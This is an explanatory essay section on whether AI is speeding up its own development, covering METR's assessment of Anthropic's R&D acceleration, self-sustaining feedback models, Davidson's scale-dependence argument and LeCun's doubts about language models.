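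But their model rules out a rapid acceleration through software alone, so its results can't be evidence that one won't happen. They also describe their experimental evidence as limited. Compute and time horizons have both risen steadily for six years, so it is hard to tell from the trends alone how closely one depends on the other. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder slowdown, because developers who can't get more compute will put more effort into algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once models can handle tasks that take tens of hours.

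### AI systems as extra researchers

If a shortage of skilled people holds AI back, AI systems could relieve it. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, and each copy can write code, start an experiment and examine the results. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in August 2026 Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks) doing research and engineering at any one time.

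Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude does at least large pieces under close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously on any part that Anthropic measured.

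These figures describe who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. In July, METR (2026) considered what it would mean for researchers to produce eight times as much code. Some of that code may add nothing, such as programs people make with AI because they enjoy it. Research also needs compute, and METR guesses that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of research.

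A simple formula that fits this guess is

speed of research ∝ (researchers' productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, making researchers 3.5 times as productive would roughly double the speed of research (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2), and making them 100 times as productive would increase it only about 13-fold. If compute and researchers can't replace each other at all, a possibility Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't rule out, the gain would stop much sooner.

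### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

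METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

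The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to METR, the 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

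METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. METR calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that an earlier jump, in spring 2026, might simply reflect Anthropic catching up with its competitors or making an unusually large increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured.

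If the compute for Anthropic's R&D experiments also grew faster, some of the credit for the acceleration should go to that compute. If it would have raised the pace to 1.5 without help from AI, AI's additional contribution would be half of the total instead of 80%. The two contributions are hard to separate because AI agents need compute to run and more compute for their experiments. As with the earlier estimates of each factor's share, the split depends partly on which one we count first.

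Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects. Users of the best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls. By the formula above, a true 12-fold productivity gain would have made research about four times as fast.

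Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make those conclusions harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

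Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. In its public risk report in August, it estimated that AI had made research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Anthropic's later figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher than that because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

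METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't mean that AI can keep speeding itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in compute, human researchers or other outside inputs. METR's assessment didn't test whether the acceleration was self-sustaining, because Anthropic was not holding those inputs fixed.

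The basic condition adds two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms make it easier or harder to find new ones. In the other, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models then help to find new algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

In the sum a + bc, a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of algorithms on capability, and c is the effect of capability on discovery. Each effect is the percentage change in the second quantity that follows from a 1% change in the first. If a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the total is 0.8, and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as useful for research and c rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up. In ordinary industries a is well below 1, because new ideas get harder to find.

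Cunningham and colleagues then use real data to estimate roughly whether AI progress is self-sustaining. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point gain on Epoch's index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and 4-fold at 15%. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but they also find that the productivity gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

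The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports are not very reliable. The return could also stop rising if AI systems can do most research tasks but lack the judgement to choose good projects, or if there isn't enough compute for experiments, training or running the AI researchers. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its view changed several times as it got more information.

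### Scale-dependent algorithms and Davidson's argument

The disagreement is sharpest over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms quickly enough to make several years of progress in one, with almost no new chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes experts as wildly divided. Some expect the feedback loop to keep getting stronger, while others think that limited compute will hold it back or that new algorithms will become too hard to find.

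Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes one of the second group's arguments, that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from a few old improvements that became more valuable as training runs grew. If compute stops growing, that source of progress disappears.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks its effect is small. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a ratio:

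r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of inputs to AI research

If r is above 1, each round of improvement is faster than the one before. Davidson gives an example of how past data can inflate estimates of r. Suppose a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Researchers who discover it early but measure it after years of scaling find a fourfold gain, most of which came from the extra compute.

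But AI companies probably measure over much shorter periods. In another made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. The company can remove the effect of scale by training a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the real gain is a factor of 2.5.

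On a logarithmic scale, that lowers the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 2 would fall to about 1.5, still well above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. So even on Davidson's figures, the correction could take r below the threshold if r is close to 1. Nobody outside the companies knows r with any precision, and Epoch AI warns that changing some of the assumptions could shift estimates of software progress almost tenfold. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements needed to do the calculation properly.

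Davidson's calculation also covers only how much a new algorithm saves once someone has found it. Finding it may take many large experiments, and a company with a fixed number of chips can't run many at once. For example, a team that tested multi-query attention only on small models could easily have dropped it. An AI that is very good at choosing experiments might need fewer of them, but there is little evidence on how many fewer.

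### Better data and new ideas

People who credit better data for AI's progress have reason to expect uneven progress in future. When human text runs short, developers can still produce synthetic data in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Business plans and legal advice are much harder to check. If this is the main limit, AI could speed up its own development while improving slowly at much other work. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, too, the "narrow" abilities needed for AI research can grow faster than the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy.

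Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, doubts that larger language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that AI needs a different design that can learn how the world behaves, remember what has happened and plan ahead. In a 2022 proposal, he described a network that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next in a video, ignoring unpredictable details. Similarly, a person who sees a glass roll off a table knows it will fall but can't say where every splinter will land.

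If LeCun is right, extrapolating compute is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because the missing ideas could come next year or in 20 years. Automated research might bring them sooner, but so far it has been better at helping with existing methods. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A few more years of rapid improvement on today's benchmarks wouldn't refute LeCun's view.

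### Observations that would favour each account

Growth in training compute will probably slow within a few years, which should help distinguish between some of the explanations. Epoch's index has recently risen about 14 points a year. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, the index would rise about 10 points a year with algorithms improving at their current pace, 8 with algorithmic progress slowing alongside compute, and 16 with automated research speeding it up. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. A fall to 8 would support Whitfill and colleagues, but the difference between 8 and 10 is small compared with the error ranges of past scores, so it would take several years to detect.

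If progress follows each new generation of chips even when companies' budgets hardly change, chip prices should matter most. If a company that stops raising its spending quickly falls behind competitors with the same chips and published methods, budgets should matter most.

To separate the effects of algorithms and data, researchers would need to repeat Patel and Han's comparison of old and new methods and datasets, using much larger models and excluding distilled ones. If new training methods brought most of the gain, that would support the case for algorithms. If an old design trained on new data did nearly as well as a new one, that would support Millidge's case for data.

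The most useful evidence about automated research would come from a company whose R&D compute stayed level for a year. If its algorithms still improved faster and faster, a shortage of compute would look much less important, and Davidson's r would probably be above 1. If a lack of chips held up the experiments of thousands of agents all year, the people who expect a compute bottleneck would have been right.

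The strongest support for LeCun's account would be a system of the sort he proposes that plans better than language models in unfamiliar physical situations, using no more training compute. His argument would be seriously weakened if ordinary language models learned to plan equally well in those situations from larger training runs alone.
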